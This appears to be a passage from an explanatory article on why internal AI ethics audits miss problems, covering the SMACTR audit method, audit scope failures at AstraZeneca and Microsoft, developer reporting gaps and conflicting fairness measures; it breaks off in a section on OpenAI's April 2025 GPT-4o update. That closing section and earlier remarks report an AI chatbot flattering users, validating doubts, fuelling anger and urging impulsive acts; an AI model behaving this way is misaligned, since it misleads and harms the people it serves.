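# Why internal AI audits miss ethical problems

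## What is an internal AI audit and how does it work?

In an internal AI audit, a company's employees examine one of its own AI systems, such as a hiring tool, a face-recognition product or a chatbot. They usually do this before release and judge the system against ethical principles that the company wrote. By 2022, Facebook, Microsoft, Google and Twitter all had teams for this work, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit AI systems or study those who do. The companies seldom publish what the teams find.

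AI audits follow the logic of financial audits, in which an accounting firm compares a company's statements with a recognised accounting standard and reports where they depart from it. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe an audit as a comparison between a product's actual behaviour and "clearly articulated expectations, standards and claims". The written expectation is the audit's criterion, and a mismatch that the auditor records is a finding. A criterion can be a number, such as a maximum gap between the error rates for men and for women, or a sentence, such as a requirement that the product not reinforce unfair bias. A system can therefore pass an audit despite a harm that no criterion covers. *Outsider Oversight* contrasts audits in this respect with algorithmic impact assessments, which are more open-ended inquiries into what a system may do to people once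 it is in use.

### Who carries out an audit

Auditors classify audits by who conducts them. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the company's employees examine the company's product. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contract partner examines it or hires someone to do so. For example, a public agency might have face-recognition software tested for bias before buying it. In a third-party, or outside, audit, the auditor is neither the company nor its contract partner, though the company may still choose and pay the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* gives two very different examples. One is the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool before it goes on sale. The other is a human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, which Facebook itself commissioned from the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018.

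Writers use "second-party" and "third-party" differently, which matters when a company announces that its product has passed an audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* counts consultants hired by the company as second parties and keeps "third-party" for people who have no contract with it, such as the ProPublica reporters who in 2016 analysed a commercial score for predicting which defendants would reoffend. By that definition, the Myanmar assessment was a second-party audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), writing about the most advanced AI developers, reserve "frontier AI auditing" for third parties who verify a developer's safety claims with deep access to non-public information. The label is therefore less informative than knowing who picked the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor got to see.

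"Internal audit" also has a narrower meaning in corporate governance, which Schuett (2023) distinguishes from the looser one in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. In the narrower sense, it is a permanent team that evaluates how well a company manages its risks and reports to the board of directors instead of to senior management. The head of this team tells the board how far it can trust the chief risk officer, whose job is to tell the board how large a risk is. The team might examine a model's behaviour, who can copy the model's files, or whether the committee that approves releases ever rejects one. An ethics team that checks a product is doing an internal audit only in the loose sense, and it may well report to the executives who want to release the product.

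Few AI developers have committed in writing to board-level internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies and gave seven of them, including OpenAI and Meta, 0% for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for a sentence that places its framework under the company's ordinary governance, "including independent internal audit". The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a company with a working audit team would still get 0% if its policy didn't mention the team. European rules mildly encourage such commitments. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation" (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*). *How frontier AI companies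 could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that the code lets each company decide whether in-house staff or somebody else provides the assurance.

### The five stages of SMACTR

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an internal audit procedure called SMACTR, named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, so they knew how a large technology company ships products. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a comparison of governance frameworks, still places SMACTR in the group that is relatively mature on auditing. However, SMACTR is a design for an audit rather than a record of common practice. In the 2022 survey, only 7% of auditors said that they used a standardised framework and set of tools.

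To show how the stages work, Raji, Smart and their co-authors invented a software consultancy, Company X, with five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. Its client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., runs photo booths and wants software that triggers the camera when it detects a smile. They chose the photo booth because it looks harmless. They also invented a second project with obvious risks, a tool for screening reports of child abuse.

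During scoping, the auditors mostly read documents and hardly touch the system itself. The product team gives them a requirements document, which describes what the product should do, and a statement of the principles it should respect. The auditors then write two documents. The first is an ethical review of the use case, in which they consider who the system is likely to affect and how, and whether the idea fits the principles at all. Raji, Smart and their co-authors want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in this review, since developers often cannot see their own assumptions. The second is a social impact assessment, in which the auditors describe possible changes to people's health, communities, rights and ways of life, and judge how severe each would be. They also look up similar products and what went wrong with them. For the photo booth, they foresee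 little worse than inconvenience and a few customers who feel left out, but for the child-abuse tool they foresee a child's death or the needless break-up of a family.

At the mapping stage, the auditors find out how the system came to be and who built it. They draw up a stakeholder map that records each person's part in the product and in the audit, so that decisions can later be traced to whoever made them. They read documents from earlier versions and interview engineers and managers at length, in a style borrowed from ethnography. They do this because individual choices, such as a dataset or a model design, may each be sensible but still combine badly. Interviews also bring out what the engineers' numbers leave out. For example, whether a system should rather miss a case or raise a false alarm is a question about values, and an engineer may have settled it without noticing.

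During mapping, the auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that makers of aircraft, chemicals and medical devices have long used. A team lists the foreseeable ways a proposed design could fail, works out what each failure would do, and ranks the failures so that the worst get attention first. The team builds the list from what people already know through published research, the experience of the designers and engineers, and the documentation of the data and the model.

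For the photo booth, one line of the analysis might list a failure (the camera does not fire), its cause (the software does not recognise the customer's expression as a smile) and its effect (the booth excludes that customer). Raji, Smart and their co-authors name the people on whom this would fall hardest: autistic people, people whose culture has other norms about smiling in a formal picture, and people who simply want a different kind of photograph. This is the audit's first concrete finding, since scoping raised exclusion only as a vague possibility, without identifying how it would happen or to whom. The auditors then use the ranking of failures to choose their tests, so a failure that nobody thinks to list gets no rank and probably no test. In 2020, Raji, Smart and their co-authors knew of nobody who had yet applied FMEA to the ethical risks of a large AI product.

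In artifact collection, the auditors go down a checklist of documents that the product team should have written during development. The most important are the model card and the datasheet. A model card describes how a model works, what it is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet describes a dataset, and particularly how it was collected. Documents are often missing or scattered across several teams, in which case the auditors can make the product team write them late, or write them themselves. In the photo booth case, the model card lists one possible misuse, taking a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet covers CelebA, the public collection of celebrity photographs used to train the smile detector. It shows that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or younger, so older people who use photo booths are poorly represented.

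The auditors don't test the system in earnest until the fourth stage. In adversarial testing, they feed it inputs chosen to provoke the failures on the FMEA list, which for the booth would be pictures designed to confuse the smile detector. They then draw up an ethical risk analysis chart, which grades each risk as high, mid or low by combining its likelihood and severity. They estimate likelihood from how often the failure occurred in the tests, and severity from the earlier assessments and interviews. In the example, the software performs worse for some groups that the training data under-represents, which puts the fairness principle at risk. The chart also lists a privacy risk, because the booth handles images of faces, which are biometric data. The auditors identify this risk by checking Company X's list of principles, which includes privacy, since no test of smile detection would reveal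 it.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the test results with the principles and write a mitigation plan with the engineers. They collect the documents from all the stages in a design history file, an idea from the medical-device industry, and summarise it in a report. For the booth, the plan could be to retrain the model on more varied faces, treat a smile as a pose rather than evidence of a mood, leave the automatic trigger off until the customer turns it on, and tell customers how the company stores their pictures. After these changes, Company X could approve the booth, but it may put the child-abuse tool on hold or cancel it.

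The walk-through leaves open how much worse the smile detector can work for some people and still be acceptable. Raji, Smart and their co-authors observe that safety engineers normally define a threshold below which they tolerate a risk, and they suggest that ethics could develop something similar, but they do not supply one. They also invented both the booth and its faults, so the example shows what each stage is for, but not how often real auditors would catch such faults.

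### Why companies audit from the inside

The main argument for internal audits is that employees have more access than outsiders. An outsider can often only send inputs to a finished system and study the outputs. Companies tend to guard training data and earlier versions of a model as trade secrets. An employee can open the dataset, compare versions, read the old design documents and question the engineers who wrote them. Most of SMACTR's second and third stages would be impossible without this access. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) shows the limits of working from outside. The audit had only part of the code behind the social network's recommendations, and it produced a list of points where the analysis could go no further. At those points, an internal auditor would have had answers from engineers and access to undisclosed settings.

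The 2022 survey supports this. None of the first-party auditors reported lacking necessary access to data or to the technical side of a system, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. The groups were tiny (12, 16 and 11 people in the whole survey), so the exact percentages mean little, but a gap between none and about half is hard to explain by chance alone.

The other argument for internal audits is timing. Outside audits tend to come after release, when the system has already done some harm. Employees can examine a product while it is still easy to change, and their findings can support a decision to drop it. In 2018, for example, it emerged that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Such cases are probably under-counted because the public has little chance to notice a product that is never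 released, so judging internal audits only by the scandals they failed to prevent can overlook their successes.

Internal audits also have less obvious advantages. Gomez and colleagues note that in-house auditors learn over time how the organisation works and can follow a fix for months to see whether it lasts. They can also examine the most sensitive material, such as the files of an unreleased model, without sending it outside the company's secure systems. Outside auditors can later use the documents from an internal audit if the company agrees to share them.

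### The limits that SMACTR's authors acknowledge

At the end of their 2020 paper, Raji and colleagues acknowledge the central problem with internal audits, which is that auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit". The auditor and the product team have the same employer and a stake in the same success. This is hard to reconcile with the software-engineering standard quoted earlier in the paper, which defines an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance". Raji and colleagues think auditors should try to stay objective, but admit that this is hard. They also warn that an audit can become an act of reputation management, done so that the company is seen doing it.

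They advise auditors to guard against this by being mindful of their own biases and the organisation's. That seems inadequate, because mindfulness doesn't change who can overrule or dismiss the auditor. Proposals for board-level audit teams go further, with a separate reporting line to the board and a cooling-off period before anyone audits work they helped to design, though Schuett concedes that senior managers often still find informal ways to exert influence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) says that whether anything follows from an internal audit depends on the goodwill of the organisation that ran it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes the choice between internal and external auditors as a trade-off, because insiders have conflicts of interest and outsiders lack access.

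The section on limits also concedes that internal audits have worked well for decades in aviation, finance and the drug industry, where they are one part of a larger system of required checks. AI companies that copied the internal audits did not automatically get the other checks. In the 2022 survey, 75% of respondents described regulation of AI audits as absent or barely present.

Internal audits are also limited by how slow they are. The authors call the audit process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and regard the slowness as a benefit, but a product team with a launch date may not see it that way.

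### Where a problem can drop out

Suppose a woman sits down in the photo booth and the camera never takes her picture because the software doesn't recognize her smile. Six things have to go right for an internal audit to prevent this.

1. Scope: Company X has to audit the booth in the first place, and to count people like her among those whose experience matters. SMACTR offers no help with the choice of system. Its authors say that they wrote it for companies that have already decided an audit is necessary.
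2. Criterion: one of the company's principles has to cover what happens to her, in words definite enough that an auditor can say the booth falls short.
3. Notice: somebody on the audit team, or somebody they interview, has to think of her.
4. Testing: the test pictures have to include expressions like hers, in conditions close enough to a real booth for the failure to show.
5. Reporting: the auditor has to write the finding down, and it has to reach a person with the authority to act, without losing its force on the way.
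6. Action: that person has to pay for the retraining, delay the launch or drop the product.

If the problem is found but not reported or acted on, at least one employee knows about it, and there may be a document that records it. If the problem is missed at the scope, criterion, notice or testing step, there is no finding, and on this point the summary report is the same as it would be for a booth that works for everyone.

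## Which systems, uses and harms are left out of the audit?

An audit's scope is the set of systems, uses, people and harms that the auditors set out to examine. A company can leave a problem out of scope by not selecting the system for audit, considering only the use it intends for the system, examining only one part of a larger system, or overlooking harm that occurred during the system's development.

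### Which systems get an audit

A company with many AI systems can't audit all of them closely. Raji and colleagues let each company choose which ones to audit and say the choice depends partly on the audit team's resources. Outside heavily regulated industries, they write, most internal audit teams choose systems by risk and ask product teams what could go wrong. But to rank its systems by risk, a company must already know what systems it has and roughly how dangerous each one is, which is part of what an audit is supposed to find out.

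The drug company AstraZeneca ran into this difficulty in 2021, when it commissioned an audit against its own AI ethics principles. Mökander and Floridi followed the company for twelve months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people for *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit and an outside firm carried it out. It was therefore a third-party audit, but AstraZeneca's staff decided much of the scope, as they would have in an internal one.

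They first had to decide what counted as AI. The internal audit department worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," one manager objected, describing the team's work as large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques.

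AstraZeneca gave up on a definition and wrote a list of examples instead. Its rules cover a program that automatically runs statistical tests to sort patients into the arms of a clinical trial, but not a researcher who runs a t-test (a routine check on whether two averages differ by more than chance) while analysing data. Systems covered by the rules get a low, medium or high risk rating, based on the dangers they pose to people and to the company and on how far they act without human judgement.

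The examples can help a manager decide about a system they already have in mind, but they aren't a list of every AI system in the company. AstraZeneca had no such list, so the auditors depended on the business to pick projects for in-depth review. A manager who believes their team doesn't work with AI has no projects to put forward. Some parts of the company hadn't heard of the rules by the time of the audit. Departments also understood risk differently. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, thought of harm to patients. Commercial staff thought of money and contracts, so they could give a low risk rating to a tool that research staff would consider dangerous.

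AstraZeneca had about four full-time staff working on AI governance for two years and still could not give its auditors a complete list of what there was to audit. Companies that put in less effort are unlikely to do better. Mökander and Floridi don't report that the audit missed any harmful system as a result, but they set out to describe the difficulties of auditing and did not measure its effects. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded the doctoral research of one of them.

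The AstraZeneca audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year, but the auditors did not test any AI systems. They used interviews and sample documents to examine the company's processes and did not examine code, datasets or model outputs, so the behaviour of the AI systems was outside the audit's scope. This surprised some of the staff, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI". Mökander and Floridi defend the approach as a good way to check how a company manages quality, and it requires less access to secrets. However, they concede that auditors who work this way cannot establish what effects a system has on people over time.

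### Uses that the company did not intend

Auditors must decide which uses of a system to consider. In SMACTR, they start from the intended use, as the product team describes it. Makers of medical devices do the same, and the intended use determines how much scrutiny a device gets. Tongue depressors are in the lowest risk class and deep brain implants are in the highest. Raji and colleagues point out that the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with very different risks. If the product team describes the intended use as identifying cats, the auditors have little reason to ask about tumours.

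Raji and colleagues therefore also want designers to anticipate foreseeable misuse. They cite research that found large gaps between the intended and actual uses of algorithms in criminal justice and web journalism. Anticipating misuse is feasible for a photo booth but much harder for a general-purpose product, whose maker may have little idea what its customers do with it.

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, is such a product. Customers rent storage, computing power and AI services such as translation from it. In mid-May 2025, Microsoft (2025) published the result of an internal review of how the Israeli military had used Azure and Microsoft's AI during the war in Gaza. *Microsoft Gaza accusations* (Combs, 2025) reports that the statement came weeks after several employees interrupted a speech by the company's head of AI to protest. Microsoft had also hired an outside firm for additional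 fact-finding. After interviews with dozens of employees and a review of documents, the company announced that it had "found no evidence to date" that anyone had used the technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It also found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

In the same statement, Microsoft said it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or the ministry's government cloud operations, which other cloud providers support. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," the company wrote.

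On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, to be done by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that this review had found evidence for parts of the story. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) mentions the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services by Israel's Ministry of Defense. By then, Microsoft had cut off some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services.

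The blind spots that Microsoft listed in May do not explain why the first review missed this. The storage was on Azure, not on the ministry's own servers or a competitor's cloud, and the second review relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. According to Smith, Microsoft never opened the ministry's files.

A likelier explanation is that the reviewers were now asking a narrower question. The first review responded to general concerns that the military was using Microsoft's technology to target civilians or cause harm. The second began with one military unit and one type of data, and Microsoft described the new allegations as "additional and precise". Reviewers can spot a suspicious storage bill more easily when they have been told what the customer is storing. This doesn't fully excuse the first review, since Microsoft's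 terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians and the company had announced that it found no breach of those terms. Microsoft has not published a list of the records that the first reviewers read, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers missed evidence in those records or never examined the records that contained it.

Microsoft had a legitimate reason not to open the ministry's files, because reading customers' data to check on their ethics would violate their privacy. But the review concerned the privacy of the people on the recordings, who were affected non-users, meaning people whom a system affects although they neither buy nor use it. They had no say in the contract that limited what the reviewers could open. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its commitments to customers.

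In June 2026, Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry (Arab News, *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry*, 2026). According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The company is changing how it reviews national-security work before signing a contract. It also plans to revisit its policies when the work or the political situation changes, and to reconsider what should trigger closer review. Employees can use a new channel to report concerns about how the company develops or deploys technology, anonymously if they wish.

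Most of these measures extend Microsoft's checks, either to an earlier stage or to uses that emerge after the contract begins. It is too early to know how well they work. They also cover only Microsoft's own business. Microsoft cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud, where Microsoft's reviewers would not see it.

### One part of a larger system

An audit that examines only a model can also miss harm that comes from how the model fits into everything around it. With the child-abuse screening tool, for example, Raji and colleagues also foresee that false alarms could overwhelm the staff. If the tool wrongly flags 5% of families in which there is no abuse, an agency that screens 10,000 such families will get 500 false alarms. An auditor who measures only the model's error rate won't learn whether the agency's caseworkers can handle 500 extra cases,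 which depends on how many caseworkers there are, how long they have for each family and what they do when the tool raises an alarm.

SMACTR's interviews with engineers help here, as does the auditors' overview of the whole engineering system, especially where several models feed into one product. These methods work only when all the parts belong to one company, because an internal auditor has no power to question another company's engineers or open its datasets.

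AstraZeneca's auditors met this obstacle too. The company's rules call for robust and inclusive training data, so the auditors asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed theirs. For systems from vendors, neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully find out. "We don't have access to that data," one employee told them, adding that attempts to get it had failed. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company holds its own systems to stricter requirements than the ones it buys, teams may outsource sensitive projects. They recommend that companies include ethical requirements in their purchasing process, which would at least raise the question before they sign a contract.

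The vendor's auditors have the opposite problem. They can inspect the training data but may not know whether a customer will use the model to summarise emails or to screen patients. Developers of general-purpose models often lack this knowledge (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, 2025). So even if both companies audit their own part carefully, a problem that appears only when the parts are combined will be outside both audits.

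### Harm done before release

SMACTR's social impact assessment covers the effects of using a system. Before anyone uses it, workers have labelled its training data, sometimes for low pay or while viewing disturbing material, and data centres have used electricity to train it. A model can pass every test of its behaviour without an auditor considering the labour or the electricity. Raji and colleagues borrow a comparison from environmental research, that of a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. The datasheet is the one place in their procedure where an auditor could ask about labour, but their sample questions don't mention pay or working conditions.

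Reuel and colleagues, in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provide the broadest evidence on which harms AI developers report. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers that evaluated both their own models and other companies'. Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail each source gave on seven kinds of social impact: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context. They also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers.

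| Kind of impact | Release reports with no evaluation (of 186) | Third-party scores in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and content-moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

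Developers' reporting averaged 0.77 and third parties' averaged 2.64, but much of the gap comes from how the sources got into the sample. Reuel and colleagues scored each release report on all seven impacts and entered a zero for every impact it left out. They found third-party work by searching for evaluations of each impact, so a paper on carbon emissions got a score for emissions and no zeros for the other six. Omissions therefore lowered only the developers' average.

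The study's own figures allow a fairer comparison. The 186 release reports received seven scores each, or 1,302 in total, of which 873 were zeros. The average of all the scores is about 0.56, but the average of the 429 scores above zero is about 1.7. The developers' overall average of 0.77 also includes 220 scores for evaluations they published after release. Those evaluations entered the sample in much the same way as the third-party work, and their scores average about 2.0. So when developers do publish an evaluation of a social impact, it is somewhat less detailed than an outsider's. Their release reports differ mainly in how often they contain no evaluation at all.

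A company that audited its model thoroughly for bias but kept the result to itself would also get a zero, because Reuel and colleagues scored publications. This probably happens quite often. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), a study based on interviews with 34 people in the field across seven countries, found that AI ethics audits tend to lack external reporting.

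The ten interviews give more direct evidence of what companies check, though ten people cannot represent an industry. One interviewee from a for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person described bias as "not a priority right now" and, given the political climate, "something we downplay". This company seems to be checking for bias less, as well as reporting less about it. Another interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad, so companies may know their environmental figures but choose not to publish them.

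Reporting on environmental impact has fallen steeply. The average score in release reports dropped from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The 2022 average covers only four models, but the average has stayed below 1 since the start of 2023. The average score for bias reporting fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. A change in which developers were releasing models could explain some of these shifts, so Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same developer. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one. The earlier reports show that people at Meta knew how to do these evaluations.

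Ignorance and lack of staff better explain other gaps. Interviewees complained that good tests do not exist for most social impacts and take a long time to invent. One from a non-profit said there weren't enough researchers to do the work. Release reports from non-profit developers score the same on average as those from industry (0.56), which suggests that the profit motive is not the only cause of the gaps, although the sample contains only twelve non-profit models.

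Sensitive content gets the most attention from both developers and outsiders. Interviewees said that it is easier to define and measure than other impacts, and that companies fear being embarrassed by offensive output. One said that toxic output fits the way corporations already think about risk, while bias and unequal performance have less to do with a company's reputation. When a company decides what to audit based on risk, it may well be ranking harms by how much they threaten the company.

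Labour is the most neglected impact. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) contained anything about the people who label data and moderate content, and the sample contained no third-party scores on the subject. Outsiders can test a finished model for bias without the developer's help, but to study its labour they would need to know how many people worked on the data, in which countries and on what tasks, and usually only the developer can tell them. Outsiders also need information from the developer to study energy use, and even the developer may lack some of it. The emissions from training a model depend on where the data centre gets its power, and one interviewee said some computing providers "will not tell you the zip code".

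## Can written principles and checklists anticipate every ethical problem?

Once a company has put the right system, uses and people in scope, its auditors still need a criterion to judge them by. A short argument suggests that some problems will get through whatever criteria they use:

1. An audit finds the ways in which a system departs from its criteria.
2. People write the criteria in advance, and those people often work for the company.
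3. Some ethical problems are ones that nobody foresaw, that people disagree about, or that the company would rather not have a rule against.
4. A system can therefore pass its audit and still have such problems.

The conclusion is modest because it leaves open how often this happens and applies equally to outside auditors who use the same criteria. Building codes are also incomplete, yet they prevent fires. AI companies accept a similar limit on their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The argument's premises need more scrutiny than its conclusion.

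An ethics audit checks a system against a set of principles. According to Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, any coherent and justifiable set can serve, and a company may write its own. These principles limit the pass-or-fail verdict more than they limit the rest of what auditors write down, because auditors can notice and record problems that no principle mentions.

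Companies can adopt published ethical guidelines instead of writing their own criteria. By 2021, more than 75 organisations, including governments, companies and non-profits, had issued such guidelines. Mökander and colleagues warn that this abundance allows "ethics shopping", in which a company mixes principles from different sources to justify what it already does. A common standard would leave less room for this, but *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a proposal for AI auditing in the EU, says there are no general audit standards. It also warns of "audit-washing", in which companies make unverifiable claims that their systems have met ethical standards.

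Criteria can also change. Medical device makers have to update their hazard analysis when they discover a new risk, and an AI company could do the same with its principles and tests. But someone has to discover the risk first, and by then it may have hurt people.

A principle can be broad enough to cover every problem, which is the obvious objection to the third premise, but it then gives an auditor little help. A rule against causing harm, for example, covers even harms that nobody has imagined. Mökander and colleagues observe that people tend to interpret ethical principles either so strictly that systems become overly mechanical or so flexibly that the principles offer no practical guidance. An auditor with only "do no harm" has to work out alone whether a chatbot that flatters its users is harming them, and two careful auditors could cite the principle for opposite answers.

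A company that writes its own criteria can leave out what it prefers not to examine. An employee of one developer told Reuel and colleagues that the company was playing down bias, which suggests that some companies do this. But companies sometimes adopt principles that go against their commercial interests. OpenAI's guidelines for its models, for example, discourage flattery, even though users often like it.

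### Shared principles, different meanings

*Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) lists 16 constraints on audits and classifies four as conceptual, meaning that better technology won't easily remove them. These four are that people do not agree on principles, values conflict, the wider effects of AI systems are hard to quantify, and simplified explanations lose information.

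The lack of agreement is easy to overlook because published guidelines look alike. According to Mökander and colleagues, most come down to five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability (roughly, that people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it). But two companies can both commit to justice and mean different things by it. Mökander and colleagues found more than six definitions of fairness in the literature they reviewed, and a system that satisfies one can be more discriminatory by another.

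Principles that everyone accepts can also conflict. Using medical records might help Company X's child-abuse screening tool find more children in danger, which would serve the safety principle, but it would intrude on families' privacy. The auditors can check the tool against each principle separately, but Company X's list has no rule for how much privacy to give up for how much safety.

Other effects matter but are hard to measure. Parents who hear about the tool might stop taking injured children to the doctor for fear that it will flag them. Some of those children would suffer months or years later, and no test of the tool's accuracy would show it. Numbers also leave out local knowledge. A caseworker may know that a child's grandmother lives next door and keeps an eye on things, while the tool has only the number of adults in the household.

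### When two fairness measures disagree

A numerical example shows the conflict between definitions of fairness most clearly. Suppose the screening tool rates 1,000 families in each of two districts, North and South, as high-risk or low-risk, and caseworkers later learn which families had a child in danger.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Families rated high-risk | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, child in danger | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
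| Families rated low-risk | 500 | 750 |
| Of these, child in danger | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Safe families wrongly rated high-risk | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Endangered families wrongly rated low-risk | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

By one measure, which statisticians call calibration, the tool treats both districts identically. A high-risk rating means a 60% chance of danger in either district, and a low-risk rating means a 20% chance, so a caseworker can respond to a rating the same way wherever the family lives.

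The error rates look much worse. A safe family in North is more than twice as likely as a safe family in South to get a high-risk rating, and may face an investigation because of it. The tool also misses half of the endangered families in South but only a quarter of those in North. An auditor whose criterion is calibration would pass the tool, while one whose criterion is equal error rates would record a serious finding, and neither would be mistaken.

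Better engineering is unlikely to get the tool through both tests. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a calibrated score can have balanced errors only if it predicts perfectly or both groups have the same base rate, which here is the share of families that are endangered. Errors are balanced when the average score for endangered families is the same in both groups, and so is the average score for safe families.

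The core of the proof is one line of algebra. Treat the tool's two ratings as scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Let p be the share of endangered families in a district, y their average score, and x the average score of the safe families. Calibration implies that the average score across the whole district equals p:

py + (1 − p)x = p, and so x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p)

Balanced errors require x and y to be the same in both districts. But p/(1 − p) is 0.67 in North and 0.43 in South, so the same x and y can satisfy the equation in both only if x is 0 and y is 1, which would mean the tool is never wrong. In the example, safe families average 0.33 in North and 0.26 in South, and endangered families average 0.50 in North and 0.40 in South.

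Even coming close on all the fairness measures requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign, so experienced caseworkers would face the same conflict.

The dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, followed this pattern. ProPublica objected that the score was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk. Later analyses found that it was equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues take no position on which measure of fairness should take priority.

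In an internal audit, the person who chooses the measure works for the company and may already know which measure the system passes. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an essay on ICLR Blogposts, a machine-learning conference's blog, argues that auditors select measures that suit their clients. The essay offers little evidence that auditors do this deliberately, but even a well-meaning company can find the measure that allows a launch more persuasive. Mökander and colleagues want companies to justify the choice in public. That would give families in North a chance to object, but companies rarely publish their internal audits.

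### What FMEA and checklists leave out

FMEA relies on what people already know, so it is good at catching failures that have happened before, in the same product or a similar one. Industries with long accident records have many past failures to learn from. Raji and colleagues credit many years of joint work by manufacturers, airlines and regulators for commercial aviation's record of about one accident per two million flights. A company releasing a new kind of AI product has no comparable history. Raji and colleagues also cite critics who fault purely risk-based governance for failing to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis.

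A team that is listing failures can also easily overlook harm from a system that works as designed. Mökander and colleagues describe a "fallacy of the broken part", the instinct to respond to a malfunction by finding the faulty component and fixing it. Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, they write that most serious accidents with automated decision-making come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. In the photo booth example, the auditors do think of customers who don't want to smile, whom the booth excludes even when the smile detector works perfectly. But somebody had to question what the client ordered to notice this problem, because a list of the detector's possible malfunctions would contain only missed smiles and false detections.

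Checklists share these limits, and people can also complete them without thinking. Raji and colleagues therefore advise against yes/no questions. An engineer can answer "Have you considered ethical risks?" by ticking a box, but needs an actual assessment to draw on when asked to describe how the team assessed those risks. They also want checklists to refer to real failures, which makes the items more concrete but keeps attention on problems that have already occurred. Mökander and colleagues add that tools covering only minimum requirements give companies little reason to exceed them.

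Metrics can narrow an audit in a different way. A value such as helpfulness is hard to measure, so a team picks something it can count, such as how often users press the thumbs-up button. The team then adjusts the product to raise the count, and soon uses it to settle arguments about whether the product is helpful. Raji and colleagues warn that metrics "should not become aims and ends in themselves". The danger is greatest when the count can rise without the product serving the value, for example when a chatbot flatters its users.

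### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later, OpenAI published a much more detailed post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The review it describes was a routine pre-release check and less thorough than SMACTR, but it also relied on employees to judge their company's product against the company's own criteria.

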